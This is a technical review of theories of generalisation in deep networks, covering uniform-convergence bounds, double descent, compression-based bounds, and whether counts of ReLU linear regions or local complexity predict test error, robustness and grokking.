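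Classical theory can still establish that these networks would generalise with enough data. *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure* (Kratsios, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) proves this for practically every standard feedforward architecture of fixed size, including transformers with a fixed sequence length, even when the weights can be arbitrarily large. But the amount of data required may be far more than anyone has. Kratsios and colleagues conclude that generalising with enough data is too coarse a property for comparing architectures, since nearly all of them have it, and recommend looking at inductive bias, symmetry, scalability and optimisation instead.

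The experiment also does not rule out bounds that depend on the data. A measure that is small after training on true labels and large after training on random ones could, in principle, explain the difference in generalisation. After 2016, many theorists looked for such measures, often based on the size of the trained weights or how far they had moved from their starting values.

### When every learned function generalises but the bound fails

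Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that the new bounds can grow with more training data even as the test error falls, which is a serious problem. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on different amounts of MNIST data, updating the weights after every example. With m training examples, the test error fell roughly as m^(−0.43), but the bounds they checked grew at least as fast as m^0.68. At those rates, sixteen times as much data cuts the test error by 70 per cent but makes the bound more than six times as large. The problem was less severe with larger batches.

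Nagarajan and Kolter argued that most bounds on the generalisation error of deep networks fail to explain generalisation because they rely on uniform convergence. A uniform bound must hold for every function in a family at once. One can shrink the family to the functions that training would return for a given data source, and even leave out any with a high test error. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that the bound can still be too loose to explain why the network generalises.

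Their simplest example is a linear classifier. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples with labels y of 1 or −1. A few inputs carry a clear signal about the label, and another 1,024,000 contain only random noise. Gradient descent starts from zero and passes through the data once. With the scales that Nagarajan and Kolter chose, the output multiplied by the correct label, which is positive when the classifier is right, is roughly as follows:

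| Example | From the signal | From the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| New example | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 | −28 |

The noise term varies by about 1 between examples. Training adds each example's noise to the weights, so the classifier responds strongly to the training noise. The stored noise has almost no effect on new examples, and the classifier makes about three errors per 100,000. But if the noise inputs of the training examples are reversed, it misclassifies all of them.

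The noise is symmetric, so the reversed data set was just as likely to be the training set as the original. A uniform bound can exclude a small share of the possible data sets, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier. Excluding every classifier's reversed data set would exclude too many. The bound therefore has to cover a classifier whose test error is near 0 but whose error on some sample is 100 per cent. This makes the guaranteed gap between sample error and test error almost 1, which is useless, even though every classifier in the family generalises well.

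Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, which they trained to tell apart points on two spheres, of radius 1 and 1.1, in 1,000 dimensions. Its test error fell as they added training data. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified every moved point, even after training on about 60,000 points. They conjecture that training large networks generally produces functions that are simple on a large scale but have tiny irregularities around the training data.

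These results apply only to two-sided bounds, which also cover cases where the error on a sample is higher than the test error, as in the reversed data. A purely one-sided bound might avoid the problem, though Nagarajan and Kolter know of no easy way to make the existing tools one-sided. The results also don't rule out success for networks trained with explicit regularisation. Finally, examples built to defeat a method don't show how often it fails on ordinary data.

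Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, proposed a way to keep most of the method. They compare the learned function h with a simpler stand-in Q and split the expected generalisation gap into three parts:

$$\big[\text{test}(h)-\text{test}(Q)\big]+\big[\text{test}(Q)-\text{train}(Q)\big]+\big[\text{train}(Q)-\text{train}(h)\big]$$

In the linear example, Q could be the same classifier with all its noise weights set to zero, which makes all three parts close to zero. Uniform convergence can show that the middle part is small because Q comes from a small family. The part comparing the two test errors needs a separate argument that noise stored from training examples has almost no effect on new ones. Negrea and colleagues accept that uniform convergence then explains only some of the generalisation. The rest depends on how training affects the particular function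 it returns, which capacity doesn't measure.

### Double descent

In the classical account, test error falls as a model grows, then rises once the growing estimation error outweighs the shrinking approximation error. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues reported a different curve, known as double descent, in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018). Test error peaks around the interpolation threshold, where the model first becomes large enough to fit the training data perfectly. It then falls again as the model grows further, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

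Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Suppose the correct output is always zero, but the training labels contain random noise of variance 1. There are n examples and d independent, normally distributed features. When many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, we choose the one with the smallest sum of squares, which is also where gradient descent from zero ends up. The average squared error on the correct output is then

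$$\frac{d}{n-d-1}\;\text{ if } d<n-1,\qquad \frac{n}{d-n-1}\;\text{ if } d>n+1$$

For 100 examples this gives:

| Features | Error due to noise |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10.0 |
| 110 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,100 | 0.1 |

With 100 features, only one set of weights fits the 100 labels, and those weights may have to be enormous. With 1,100 features, many sets of weights fit the same noise, including some with very small weights. The larger model has more capacity in every sense and contains all the functions of the smaller ones, but its predictions are better.

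More data can increase the error. With 200 features, going from 100 examples to 190 raises it from 1.0 to 21, because the model can then only just fit the data. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) studies this effect.

The example works so well because the correct weights are all zero, so preferring small weights is exactly right. If the correct function instead used some of these features strongly, then with 1,100 features and 100 examples, the smallest weights that fit would capture on average only 9 per cent of the squared signal. Extra capacity helps only if the method of choosing among functions that fit the data suits the task.

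The peak in test error is well known, but many experiments don't show it. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that test error fell as networks grew in most of its experiments, and that double descent appeared when noise was added to the training labels. A well-known demonstration, which *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) reproduces, used CIFAR-10 with 15 per cent of the training labels deliberately wrong. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) says that the peak generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size, and that the number of parameters may be a poor measure of complexity.

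None of this supports a simple capacity account, because a steady fall in test error, with no peak, is just as hard to reconcile with the idea that a richer family of functions generalises worse.

### Wilson's reply

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that none of these results requires a new theory of generalisation. In his view, a learner with an enormous family of functions can avoid overfitting if it has a soft preference for simple ones, so that it uses complicated functions only when simpler ones don't fit the data.

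Wilson's example is a polynomial with many terms and a penalty that grows with the power of x. If the data follow a simple curve, the fitted polynomial mostly uses low powers. If the data are noise, it uses high powers and still fits the noise. He also reports that Gaussian processes, a much older method, fit CIFAR-10 perfectly even with some labels altered, and that their accuracy on new images declines gradually as the share of altered labels rises. Zhang and colleagues had seen the same gradual decline in neural networks.

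The guarantee that he relies on is a small change to the bound for M functions. Before seeing the data, we give every function h in a countable family a prior weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function satisfies

$$\text{test error}(h)\;\le\;\text{training error}(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

To prove this, we start with one fixed function h, for which the probability that the test error exceeds the training error by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). We set this bound equal to δP(h), the failure probability we allow for h, and solve for t. The failure probabilities of all the functions add up to at most δ, so the result holds for all of them at once with probability at least 1 − δ.

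If all M functions have equal weight, 1/P(h) is M and we recover the earlier bound, as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) notes. With unequal weights, each function's penalty depends on its own weight instead of the family's capacity, so adding a million unlikely functions needn't change the penalty of a likely one.

One natural choice is to give more weight to functions with short descriptions. If a trained network fits in a file of C bits, Wilson's version replaces ln(1/P(h)) with C ln 2 + 2 ln C. For 50,000 images and 95 per cent confidence, the penalty is:

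| File | Bits | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, 32 bits per weight | 52.8 million | 19.1 |
| 10,000 bytes | 80,000 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 bytes | 8,000 | 0.24 |
| 500 bytes | 4,000 | 0.17 |

If a network made no training errors and could be compressed to 1,000 bytes, then with high confidence its test error would be at most 24 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for random guessing among ten classes. This limit doesn't depend on how many weights the network had before compression.

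There are 10^50,000 ways to label 50,000 images with ten classes, so a file that reproduces a typical random labelling needs about 166,000 bits. The penalty is then 1.07. Because an error rate cannot exceed 1, the bound gives no guarantee, which is correct because the true error is 90 per cent. Unlike VC dimension, this measure can distinguish Zhang and colleagues' two runs.

PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from single functions to distributions over functions, which can reduce the number of bits required. Wilson cites one that puts the error of a network with millions of weights at no more than 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10. To get the same bound from the simpler formula, even a network with no training errors would need to fit in about 490 bytes. He adds that larger networks can give tighter bounds because they often compress better after training.

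Nagarajan and Kolter also proved that PAC-Bayes bounds are nearly vacuous in their settings, so their examples remain a difficulty. In the linear example, a file containing only the signal weights would be tiny and would come with an excellent guarantee, but that guarantee would apply to the classifier in the file, not the one that gradient descent produced. Likewise, whenever compression changes a network's predictions, a guarantee for the compressed network may not hold for the original.

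### Does the bound explain the preference?

The bound explains why a network that fits the data and compresses well should generalise, but not why training finds such a network. The formula gives a useful number only after someone has trained the network, compressed it and measured the size of the file.

Sterkenburg and colleagues make a broader objection. In the classical theory, a small family has a small generalisation gap whatever the world is like, although even its best function may perform poorly. The newer accounts rely on a preference for certain individual functions, described as simple. They argue that calling these functions simple makes the preference sound like a familiar principle of good reasoning, when it is an assumption about which functions suit the data. They know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of individual functions to generalisation as the classical theorems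 do for families.

The countable-hypothesis bound holds for every choice of prior, so it is not such a theorem, though it resembles one. We could choose a code in which bizarre functions have short descriptions and sensible image classifiers have long ones. The inequality would still be true, but it would be useless for photographs because no function with a short description would fit them. Sterkenburg and colleagues make this point about PAC-Bayes compression bounds, which are tight only when the functions that fit the data are also compressible under the chosen prior.

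Wilson answers part of this by citing evidence that both neural networks and real-world data favour low Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces something). If so, the networks' preference suits the data, which explains why it helps. But this match is an empirical finding, not a consequence of the theorem. The prior also can't be tuned to the training data after the fact, so a small file is evidence that the images have structure an ordinary code can capture.

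On balance, Wilson is right that large families can have good guarantees, and Sterkenburg and colleagues are right that those guarantees require a suitable preference. The bound explains why compressible networks generalise, but it leaves open why training on real data produces compressible networks, which depends on where the preference comes from.

Other properties of a trained network besides its compressed size can replace capacity in a bound. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2026) studies networks trained with squared loss and a penalty on large weights, where the inputs are fixed and only the labels are noisy. Its bound on the expected gap is of the order of √(D/n), where D is an effective dimension calculated from the trained network. For one hidden layer of ReLU units, the paper limits D using the number of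 activation regions that contain data and how much the network's gradients vary within each region. Empty regions don't count, however many the architecture could form. Kharel and colleagues can't yet predict the number of occupied regions without strong assumptions, so they measure it after training.

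## Do counts of linear regions track test error?

The number of linear regions in a trained network predicts its test error poorly. In some experiments the networks with lower test error had more regions, in others they had fewer, and in others they had about as many but in different places. Measures of how much the function bends between inputs predict test error better, at least among networks that already fit their training data.

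These experiments each count only some of a network's linear regions. Stargalla and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* that even approximating the total is computationally hard for networks with two or more hidden layers, so researchers count regions along lines, on planes or in small neighbourhoods of the data.

### Equal counts, unequal bending

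Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, compared region counts with a measure they call absolute deviation. Take two inputs x₀ and x₁ and move from one to the other in a straight line, with t running from 0 to 1. The network's output traces a graph made of straight pieces. Now draw one straight line a(t) between the two ends of that graph. The absolute deviation is the area between them:

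$$\|x_1-x_0\|\int_0^1\big|f\big(x_0+t(x_1-x_0)\big)-a(t)\big|\,dt,\qquad a(t)=f(x_0)+t\,\big(f(x_1)-f(x_0)\big)$$

A few functions of one input show that this has little to do with the number of pieces. The zigzags below start and end at 0, so a(t) is 0 and the deviation is half the height of the peaks.

| Function between 0 and 1 | Pieces | Absolute deviation |
|---|---|---|
| two peaks of height 1 | 4 | 0.5 |
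| two peaks of height 0.01 | 4 | 0.005 |
| 512 peaks of height 0.01 | 1,024 | 0.005 |
| the straight line 1,000x | 1 | 0 |

The first two functions bend at the same three points, but one deviates a hundred times as far from a straight line as the other. The third has 256 times as many pieces as the first but a hundredth of its deviation. The last row shows that deviation measures bending, since a straight line has zero deviation at any slope.

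Gamba and colleagues counted regions in real image classifiers by following 1,024 closed loops through the space of images. Each loop connects a training image to copies of itself shifted by a few pixels, so it stays close to realistic images. They repeatedly calculated the distance to the next boundary and stepped across it, which finds practically every region longer than a millionth of a unit. Earlier methods checked evenly spaced points along a path and could miss small regions.

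### Wider networks, more regions, less bending

Their main experiment used ResNet18, a standard convolutional network with skip connections, in versions of increasing width (the standard width is 64). They trained each version on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs, with 20 per cent of the training labels wrong and no explicit regularisation, and averaged the results of three runs.

| Width | Training error | Test error | Absolute deviation | Regions along the loops |
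|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 4 | above 30% | falls | low | rise |
| 4 to 16 | reaches zero at 16 | rises to its peak | rises to its peak | rise |
| 16 to 64 | zero | falls | falls | rise |

Test error again showed double descent, with its peak at width 16. Beyond that width, the number of linear regions kept growing, but neighbouring regions computed increasingly similar functions. The region count has no peak, so it can't explain why test error starts falling again.

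Absolute deviation also has limits, because a low value is a good sign only in a network that fits its training set. The narrowest networks had low deviation because they hadn't fitted the data, and a network that gives every image the same output has a deviation of zero and an error of 90 per cent. Gamba and colleagues intended the measure as a comparison for region counts and did not propose it as a new predictor of generalisation.

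They also varied the share of wrong labels while keeping the architecture fixed. The region count didn't change in a consistent direction. ResNet18 had more regions when trained on noisy labels than on clean ones on 78 to 100 per cent of the loops, depending on the amount of noise. VGG8, a convolutional network with eight layers, had more regions on almost none of them. Absolute deviation rose on almost every loop for both networks. Across loops within a single network, the rank correlation between region count and absolute deviation was between −0.15 and 0.27.

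When Gamba and colleagues pooled all their trained networks, they found that networks with the same region density could have very different test errors. Absolute deviation predicted test error better than region density did. Novak and others had similarly found that, in fully connected networks, generalisation correlated with sensitivity to small changes in the input but only weakly with region density.

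### Where the regions go late in training

So far these are comparisons between finished networks. A different pattern appears when researchers follow one network for a very long time.

Grokking is when a network starts to do well on new data long after it has fitted its training data. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) found that robustness to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to cause a mistake, shows a similar delay in many ordinary settings. A ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 began to resist adversarial examples after about 10,000 training steps, and by 200,000 steps it was almost as accurate on them as on unaltered images.

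They tracked local complexity at the same time. Around each of about a thousand data points, they moved 0.005 each way along 25 random directions and counted the units that were on at some of these new points and off at others. This count usually fell at first, rose until the network had fitted its training data, then fell again. The second fall always came before the late gain in robustness or test accuracy.

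During that second fall, pictures of planes through the training images show the regions around the images growing larger and region boundaries crowding together near the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. Late in one MNIST training run, Humayun and colleagues counted regions in four windows of equal area. The two windows on the decision boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions, and the two away from it contained 33,273 and 32,018.

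Ordinary test accuracy tracks local complexity much less closely than robustness does. In the convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, test accuracy peaked while local complexity was rising, then held steady while complexity fell. In fully connected networks trained on MNIST, test accuracy peaked even earlier when the weights started at the usual scale. It rose late in training only when Humayun and colleagues started the weights at eight times that scale, which is known to delay generalisation.

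Batch normalisation weakens the link further. It rescales the input to each unit using averages over the current batch, and it tends to pull region boundaries towards the training data. When Humayun and colleagues added it to a convolutional network, local complexity went up and the late gain in robustness disappeared. In a ResNet18 with batch normalisation trained on ImageNet, local complexity kept rising. Most high-performing image classifiers of the time used batch normalisation, so networks evidently don't need sparse regions around the data to generalise well.

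### Fewer near the data, as many overall

Hanin and Rolnick found nearly constant counts on whole lines and planes, but the regions near the data could still have become much sparser. Suppose 99 evenly spaced joints divide the interval from 0 to 1 into 100 pieces, with one class of data near 0.2 and the other near 0.8. About ten joints lie within 0.05 of each class. If training moves all 99 joints into the range between 0.4 and 0.6, none remain near the data, but the interval still has 100 pieces.

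*Tangent Space Sensitivity and Distribution of Linear Regions in ReLU Networks* (2020) gives this picture theoretical support: under simple assumptions, the number of regions neither rises nor falls during learning, except in unrealistic cases. But relocation doesn't explain everything, because the distance from typical inputs to the nearest boundary also stayed roughly constant in Hanin and Rolnick's networks. This is probably because they stopped training after 20 epochs. In one of Humayun and colleagues' MNIST runs, with 1,000 images in batches of 200, the final fall began after about 10,000 steps, or 2,000 epochs.

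We can be less sure that the total number of regions stays constant through this late phase. The four window counts come from a single moment in training, so they show where the regions were then but not how many there had been before. Humayun and colleagues also found that local complexity fell around randomly chosen points. They took this as a sign that the boundaries had gathered in places their random points rarely hit, and the pictures support this for a few planes. The researchers don't know why the migration comes so late.

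Another concern is the measurement itself, which *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) criticizes for depending on settings that must be tuned for each architecture and for applying only to piecewise-linear activation functions. The second criticism is a little harsh, since Humayun and colleagues saw similar curves in networks with GELU units, a smoothed version of ReLU. But GELU units have no sharp boundaries to count, so it is less clear what the number means for those networks.

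### Local complexity with noisy biases

Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, define local complexity more rigorously. With fixed weights, a region boundary either passes through a given point or misses it, so the density of boundaries at that point is awkward to define. They therefore add a little random noise, with standard deviation σ, to every bias, which shifts each boundary slightly. The density at an input x is then the expected amount of boundary inside a tiny ball around x, divided by the ball's volume. The local complexity (LC) is the average of this density over the data.

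A network with one hidden unit, max(0, wx − β), has its joint at x = β/w. When the threshold is noisy, the density of joints at x is |w|ρ(wx), where ρ is the bell curve of the threshold, centred on β with standard deviation σ. With w = 2, β = 2 and σ = 0.1, the joint is at x = 1, and the density is 8.0 there, 1.1 at x = 1.1 and 0.003 at x = 1.2. The density integrates to exactly 1 over the whole line because the unit always has one joint. Local complexity can therefore be high or almost zero for the same number of joints, depending on where the data are.

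For a whole network, Patel and Montúfar derive

$$\text{LC}\;\approx\;\sum_{\text{units } i}\mathbb{E}\Big[\|\nabla z_i(x)\|\;\rho_i\big(z_i(x)\big)\;\mathbf{1}_i(x)\Big]$$

Here z_i is the unit's weighted sum before the bias, and the average is over the data and the noise. The factor 1_i(x) is 1 if the unit can affect the output through later units that are switched on, and 0 otherwise. The other two factors, the steepness of the sum and its closeness to the threshold, are the ones used in Hanin and Rolnick's crossing argument.

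The formula makes it possible to relate region density to other properties of the network. One is the local rank of a layer, which is the number of independent directions in which the layer's sums move when the input changes slightly. A layer with low local rank has learned to ignore most changes to the input. Patel and Montúfar prove that

$$\text{LC}\;\le\;K\sum_{\ell}\sqrt{\text{local rank of layer }\ell}$$

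where K depends on the number of inputs, the steepest gradient and the noise. They also prove a bound in the other direction, using a count of only the directions that matter more than some small amount. So low-dimensional features and sparse regions tend to go together. In networks trained on synthetic data with 100 inputs, the correlation between local complexity and local rank was 0.85 at the second layer and 0.99 at the fourth. On MNIST the relationship was messier.

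Another property is total variation (TV), which here means the average steepness of the output over the data. Leaving out some terms that are usually small,

$$\text{TV}\;\lesssim\;\frac{\max_\ell C_\ell}{c\,L}\,\text{LC}$$

where C_ℓ is the most that the layers after layer ℓ can magnify a change, L is the number of layers and c is a constant. If those layers don't magnify much, a network with low local complexity must be fairly flat around its data, and small changes to an input will rarely change its class. This would explain why the late thinning of regions accompanies robustness.

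The explanation seems to work only some of the time. Patel and Montúfar repeated the MNIST experiment with starting weights at twice the usual scale, and local complexity and total variation both fell as robustness rose. With weights at the usual scale, robustness still rose and local complexity still fell, but total variation sometimes rose too. In those runs the inequality still held because C_ℓ had grown, but a flatter output can't be why the networks became more robust.

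The third link is to the size of the weights. The upper limit on local complexity grows with the overall size of the weights raised to the power of the number of layers, so halving that size in a four-layer network lowers the limit sixteenfold. Weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, should therefore reduce the density of regions near the data. In shallow networks trained on MNIST, Patel and Montúfar found that larger penalties led to lower local complexity and an earlier drop. But in experiments by Humayun and colleagues, more weight decay sometimes hastened the migration and sometimes delayed it.

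Patel and Montúfar's measure depends on the weights as well as the function, so part of any fall in it could come from a change of scale. For example, dividing the weight and bias of the unit max(0, 2x − 2) by ten and multiplying its output weight by ten leaves the network's function unchanged. But noise of the same size now moves the joint ten times as far, so the density at x = 1 drops from 8.0 to 0.8. This rescaling wouldn't affect the method of Humayun and colleagues, which only checks which units switch.

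Neither group has bounded the generalisation gap in terms of local complexity. Patel and Montúfar expect such a bound to be possible and leave it to future work.

### Networks trained without labels

Self-supervised networks have far fewer linear regions than ordinary classifiers, but the accuracies that Muthivhi and van Zyl report don't show them doing very well. This is evidence against the idea that fewer regions mean better generalisation.

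| Method | Uses labels | MNIST regions | MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST regions | Fashion-MNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | yes | 12,817 | 88.0% | 78,178 | 80.1% |
| SupCon | yes | 11,349 | 85.6% | 40,988 | 80.7% |
| Triplet loss | yes | 7,365 | 85.3% | 41,413 | 82.0% |
| MoCo | no | 8,731 | 66.4% | 35,996 | 70.9% |
| SimCLR | no | 4,297 | 83.5% | 8,080 | 75.7% |
| BYOL | no | 3,730 | 67.7% | 20,946 | 76.4% |
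| SimSiam | no | 3,653 | 79.2% | 10,731 | 75.2% |

Across the seven methods, networks with more regions tended to be more accurate. The rank correlation is 0.61 on MNIST and 0.64 on Fashion-MNIST, although seven methods are too few to rule out chance. The comparison is also confounded, because the networks with the most regions are mostly those that used labels, which improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to regions.

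Muthivhi and van Zyl instead emphasise that self-supervised training can match supervised accuracy with fewer regions. SupCon, which uses labels to pull images of the same class together, reached 83.7 per cent on MNIST with about 7,200 regions, and the self-supervised method SimCLR was almost as accurate with 4,297. Their point holds for those two methods, but MoCo, which is also self-supervised, had twice as many regions as SimCLR and was much less accurate, so self-supervised training doesn't reliably achieve high accuracy with few regions.

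They also made a network fail on purpose. Like SimCLR, SimSiam matches altered copies of an image, but without a component called the prediction head, it can satisfy its objective by giving every image nearly the same output. When they removed that component, the network lost about 95 per cent of its regions within 150 steps. The usual warning sign, a shrinking spread in the network's outputs, appeared only after about 400 steps. A sudden loss of regions may therefore be a useful warning, but specifically of this kind of failure, in which a network stops distinguishing its inputs.

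### Inputs unlike the training data

Nobody seems to have directly compared region density with error on data from a different source than the training set. There is reason to expect a weak connection, at least for inputs far outside the training range. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) explains that the outermost regions of a ReLU network have no outer edge, so the network extends its last affine piece forever.

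Suppose a network matches x² at evenly spaced points between 0 and 1, with linear pieces between them. At x = 3, the correct output is 9. With four pieces, the last has a slope of 1.75 and the network outputs 4.5. With 1,000 pieces, the last has a slope of 1.999 and the output is about 5.0. The extra pieces reduce the largest error inside the training range from 0.016 to 0.00000025, but they reduce the error at x = 3 only from 4.5 to about 4.0.

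For milder shifts, such as blurred or noisy photographs, the evidence is about measures related to region counts. *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks* (2021) calculates an error bound for each activation region from the training examples in and around it. Discarding the test images with the worst bounds raised accuracy on the rest by up to 20 percentage points, including on test sets with unfamiliar kinds of image. The bounds help because they reflect how well the training data cover a region, which a count of regions doesn't measure.

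*Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2026) proposes a measure of the overall complexity of a network's features. Across checkpoints of networks trained on CIFAR images, this measure had a rank correlation of −0.88 with accuracy on shifted data. But a simpler measure, the size of the features, had a slightly stronger correlation of −0.91.

Low-dimensional features, which Patel and Montúfar connect to low local complexity, may even reduce accuracy when the test data differ from the training data. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) links these features to higher test accuracy on familiar data, but also cites work in which accuracy on unfamiliar data and the rank of the features fell together from layer to layer. If region density behaves like feature dimension, having fewer linear regions near the training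 data could improve accuracy on familiar test images and reduce it on unfamiliar ones.

### Why a correlation isn't enough

The raw number of linear regions can correlate either positively or negatively with test error. Among networks that fit their training data, those with lower absolute deviation tend to have lower test error. Lower local complexity late in training is associated with better robustness. Related measures behave similarly during grokking. *Less is More* (2025) found that the local dimension of a language model's features dropped as validation accuracy rose, and *Grokking as Simplification* reports a linear relationship between test loss and a measure of how many distinct linear computations a network performs.

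Even the strongest of these correlations are easy to overrate. *Neural Expansion* (2026) measures how far one can move from a training image before the predicted class changes, and finds a correlation of 0.99 with test accuracy over ten epochs of MNIST training. But any quantity that grows steadily over those epochs, including the epoch number, will correlate strongly with test accuracy. Comparisons between networks have a similar problem. When Gamba and colleagues widened ResNet18, they changed the number of weights, the training dynamics and the range of solutions that fit the data, and any of these could have lowered both the deviation and the test error.

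Sparse regions near the data may be a result of good learning rather than a cause of it. A classifier that has learned its task well gives steady answers around each image and changes its answer somewhere between images. A piecewise-linear function can only do that by putting most of its bends between the images.

Region counts can also change without affecting performance. If we added a thousand units to a trained network, each with an output weight of a trillionth, the network would gain many regions, but its test error would almost certainly not change.

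## Does changing the number of regions or layers change performance?

Forcing a small network to form more linear regions can make it far more accurate on smooth curves, but it made no lasting difference to a large image classifier. On a speech task, a network with one hidden layer matched a three-layer network of the same size after being trained to imitate better networks, but shallow networks trained by imitation did much worse on photographs. Experiments like these give better evidence about causes than correlations do, but most change several things at once.

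### Forcing a network to fold

Milkert and colleagues devised a training method that guarantees a network has many regions. Each layer computes a triangle function like Telgarsky's mirror map, except that the peak can be anywhere between 0 and 1. Wherever the peaks are, each layer doubles the number of regions, so d layers produce 2^d regions. Gradient descent adjusts the peak positions, and a formula converts them into weights.

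The network's output is a sum of the waves from all the layers. To stop this sum from becoming jagged, Milkert and colleagues require it to approach a differentiable function as the number of layers grows. That fixes the height s of each wave:

$$s_{i+1}=s_i\,(1-a_{i+1})\,a_{i+2}$$

If every peak is at ½, each wave is a quarter as high as the one before, which gives Yarotsky's parabola. Other peak positions give other smooth curves. After this first stage, ordinary training can change any weight, so the method no longer guarantees 2^d pieces.

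Gradient descent can't easily increase the number of joints by itself. The gradient reflects only the effect of very small changes in the weights, which usually move existing joints without creating new ones.

Milkert and colleagues tested the method on four smooth curves, using networks with five hidden layers of four units and 500 evenly spaced points. They trained 30 networks of each kind. For y = x³, the mean squared errors, in millionths, were:

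| Training method | Best run | Average run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random start | 21.1 | 72,000 |
| Folded start, then ordinary training | 0.763 | 38.9 |
| Folds kept in the first stage, heights free | 0.164 | 10.2 |
| Folds kept in the first stage, heights set by the formula | 0.0786 | 0.527 |

The averages overstate the benefit because about half of the ordinary networks collapsed, with every unit in some layer switched off. The best runs are a fairer comparison, and there the error still fell by a factor of 268.

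That is about what we should expect from the extra pieces. Joining evenly spaced points on x³ with N straight lines gives a mean squared error of about 0.1/N⁴. With eight pieces, the error is 24 millionths, close to that of the best ordinary network. With 32 pieces, the number that five folds guarantee, it is 0.095 millionths, close to that of the best folded network.

But a network doesn't need depth to get its error well below 21 millionths. One hidden layer of 20 units can form 21 pieces, which would bring the error down to about 0.5 millionths. The ordinary deep networks also had 20 hidden units, so their much larger error came from training rather than a lack of capacity.

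Performance also depends on more than the number of pieces. The last two methods in the table guarantee the same number of pieces in the first stage, but their average errors differ by a factor of 19. For tanh(3x), another of the curves, the factor is about 450. For x¹¹, starting with folds and then training normally barely reduced the best run's error, from 21.9 millionths to 18.6.

The method reduces expressive capacity during the first stage, because a few peak positions determine the whole function. All four targets curve in only one direction between 0 and 1, and the user has to specify that direction. The folded networks therefore had more regions but could represent only a much smaller family of functions, and that family suited the targets.

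### Ten points and the gaps between them

The folded networks also did better on new points. Milkert and colleagues trained networks on only ten points and tested them on ten others between these. The lowest error on x³ fell from 241 millionths to 5.65 millionths. It fell about thirtyfold for the sine and tanh curves, but only threefold for x¹¹. They conclude that extra regions can help even when a network has more regions than data points.

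For comparison, if the ten training points are evenly spaced, connecting them with straight lines gives an error of about 29 millionths halfway between neighbours. The best ordinary network's error was eight times as large, and the best folded network's was a fifth as large.

A network has to bend between the training points to beat the straight lines, and the data alone don't determine how it should bend. More regions make those bends possible, but the network could just as easily bend the wrong way. The folded networks bent the right way because their training favoured smooth curves that bend in one direction. The result is therefore at least as much evidence for a suitable inductive bias as for the value of extra regions. An experiment could separate the two by forcing the same number of regions without the smoothness rule and comparing the errors on new points.

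### From curves to photographs

The advantage disappeared on a much larger task. VGG-16 is a convolutional network that ends in several fully connected layers. Milkert and colleagues replaced those layers with many small folding networks and retrained the model on ImageNet, starting from pretrained convolutional weights. The folded version was ahead early on, but the two versions finished with comparable accuracy, slightly above the original 73.3 per cent. The early lead is hard to interpret because the learning rates differed by a factor of ten.

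Small errors matter more in regression than in classification. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a score of 3.0 for "cat" and 1.0 for "dog". An error of 0.01 in either score doesn't change the answer. In a regression task, the same error produces a squared error of 0.0001, over a thousand times the best folded network's average squared error on x³. Milkert and colleagues suggest that very precise decision boundaries may not matter much for problems like ImageNet. They expect the method to be more useful on a large regression task, but they haven't tried one yet.

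The last layers may also have had little left to do, since the convolutional layers had already learned features that separate the classes. The experiment doesn't show whether more regions in the earlier layers would help.

### Teaching a shallow network to imitate a deep one

Ba and Caruana (2013), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, tested the value of depth by training networks with only one hidden layer to recognise speech sounds in TIMIT, a collection of recorded sentences. They trained some on the correct labels and others to imitate the averaged outputs of nine deep convolutional networks.

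The imitators learned to reproduce the ensemble's score for each of 183 labels. These scores contain more information than the correct label alone, because they also show which wrong labels are nearly right.

| Network | Weights | Trained on | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of 8,000 units | 12 million | labels | 23.1% |
| One layer of 400,000 units | 180 million | labels | 23.6% |
| Three layers of 2,000 units | 12 million | labels | 21.9% |
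| One convolutional layer, then three of 2,000 units | 13 million | labels | 19.5% |
| Ensemble of nine convolutional networks | 125 million | labels | 18.5% |
| One layer of 8,000 units | 12 million | ensemble's scores | 21.6% |
| One layer of 400,000 units | 180 million | ensemble's scores | 20.0% |

With 12 million weights, the shallow imitator was slightly more accurate than the three-layer network. A shallow network of that size can therefore represent a function at least as good as the one the three-layer network learned. Shallow networks trained on labels hadn't learned such a function, even with fifteen times as many weights, so a lack of capacity can't explain why they did worse.

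The imitating networks also improved whenever Ba and Caruana trained them to copy a more accurate teacher, which suggests that these networks hadn't reached the limit of what they could represent.

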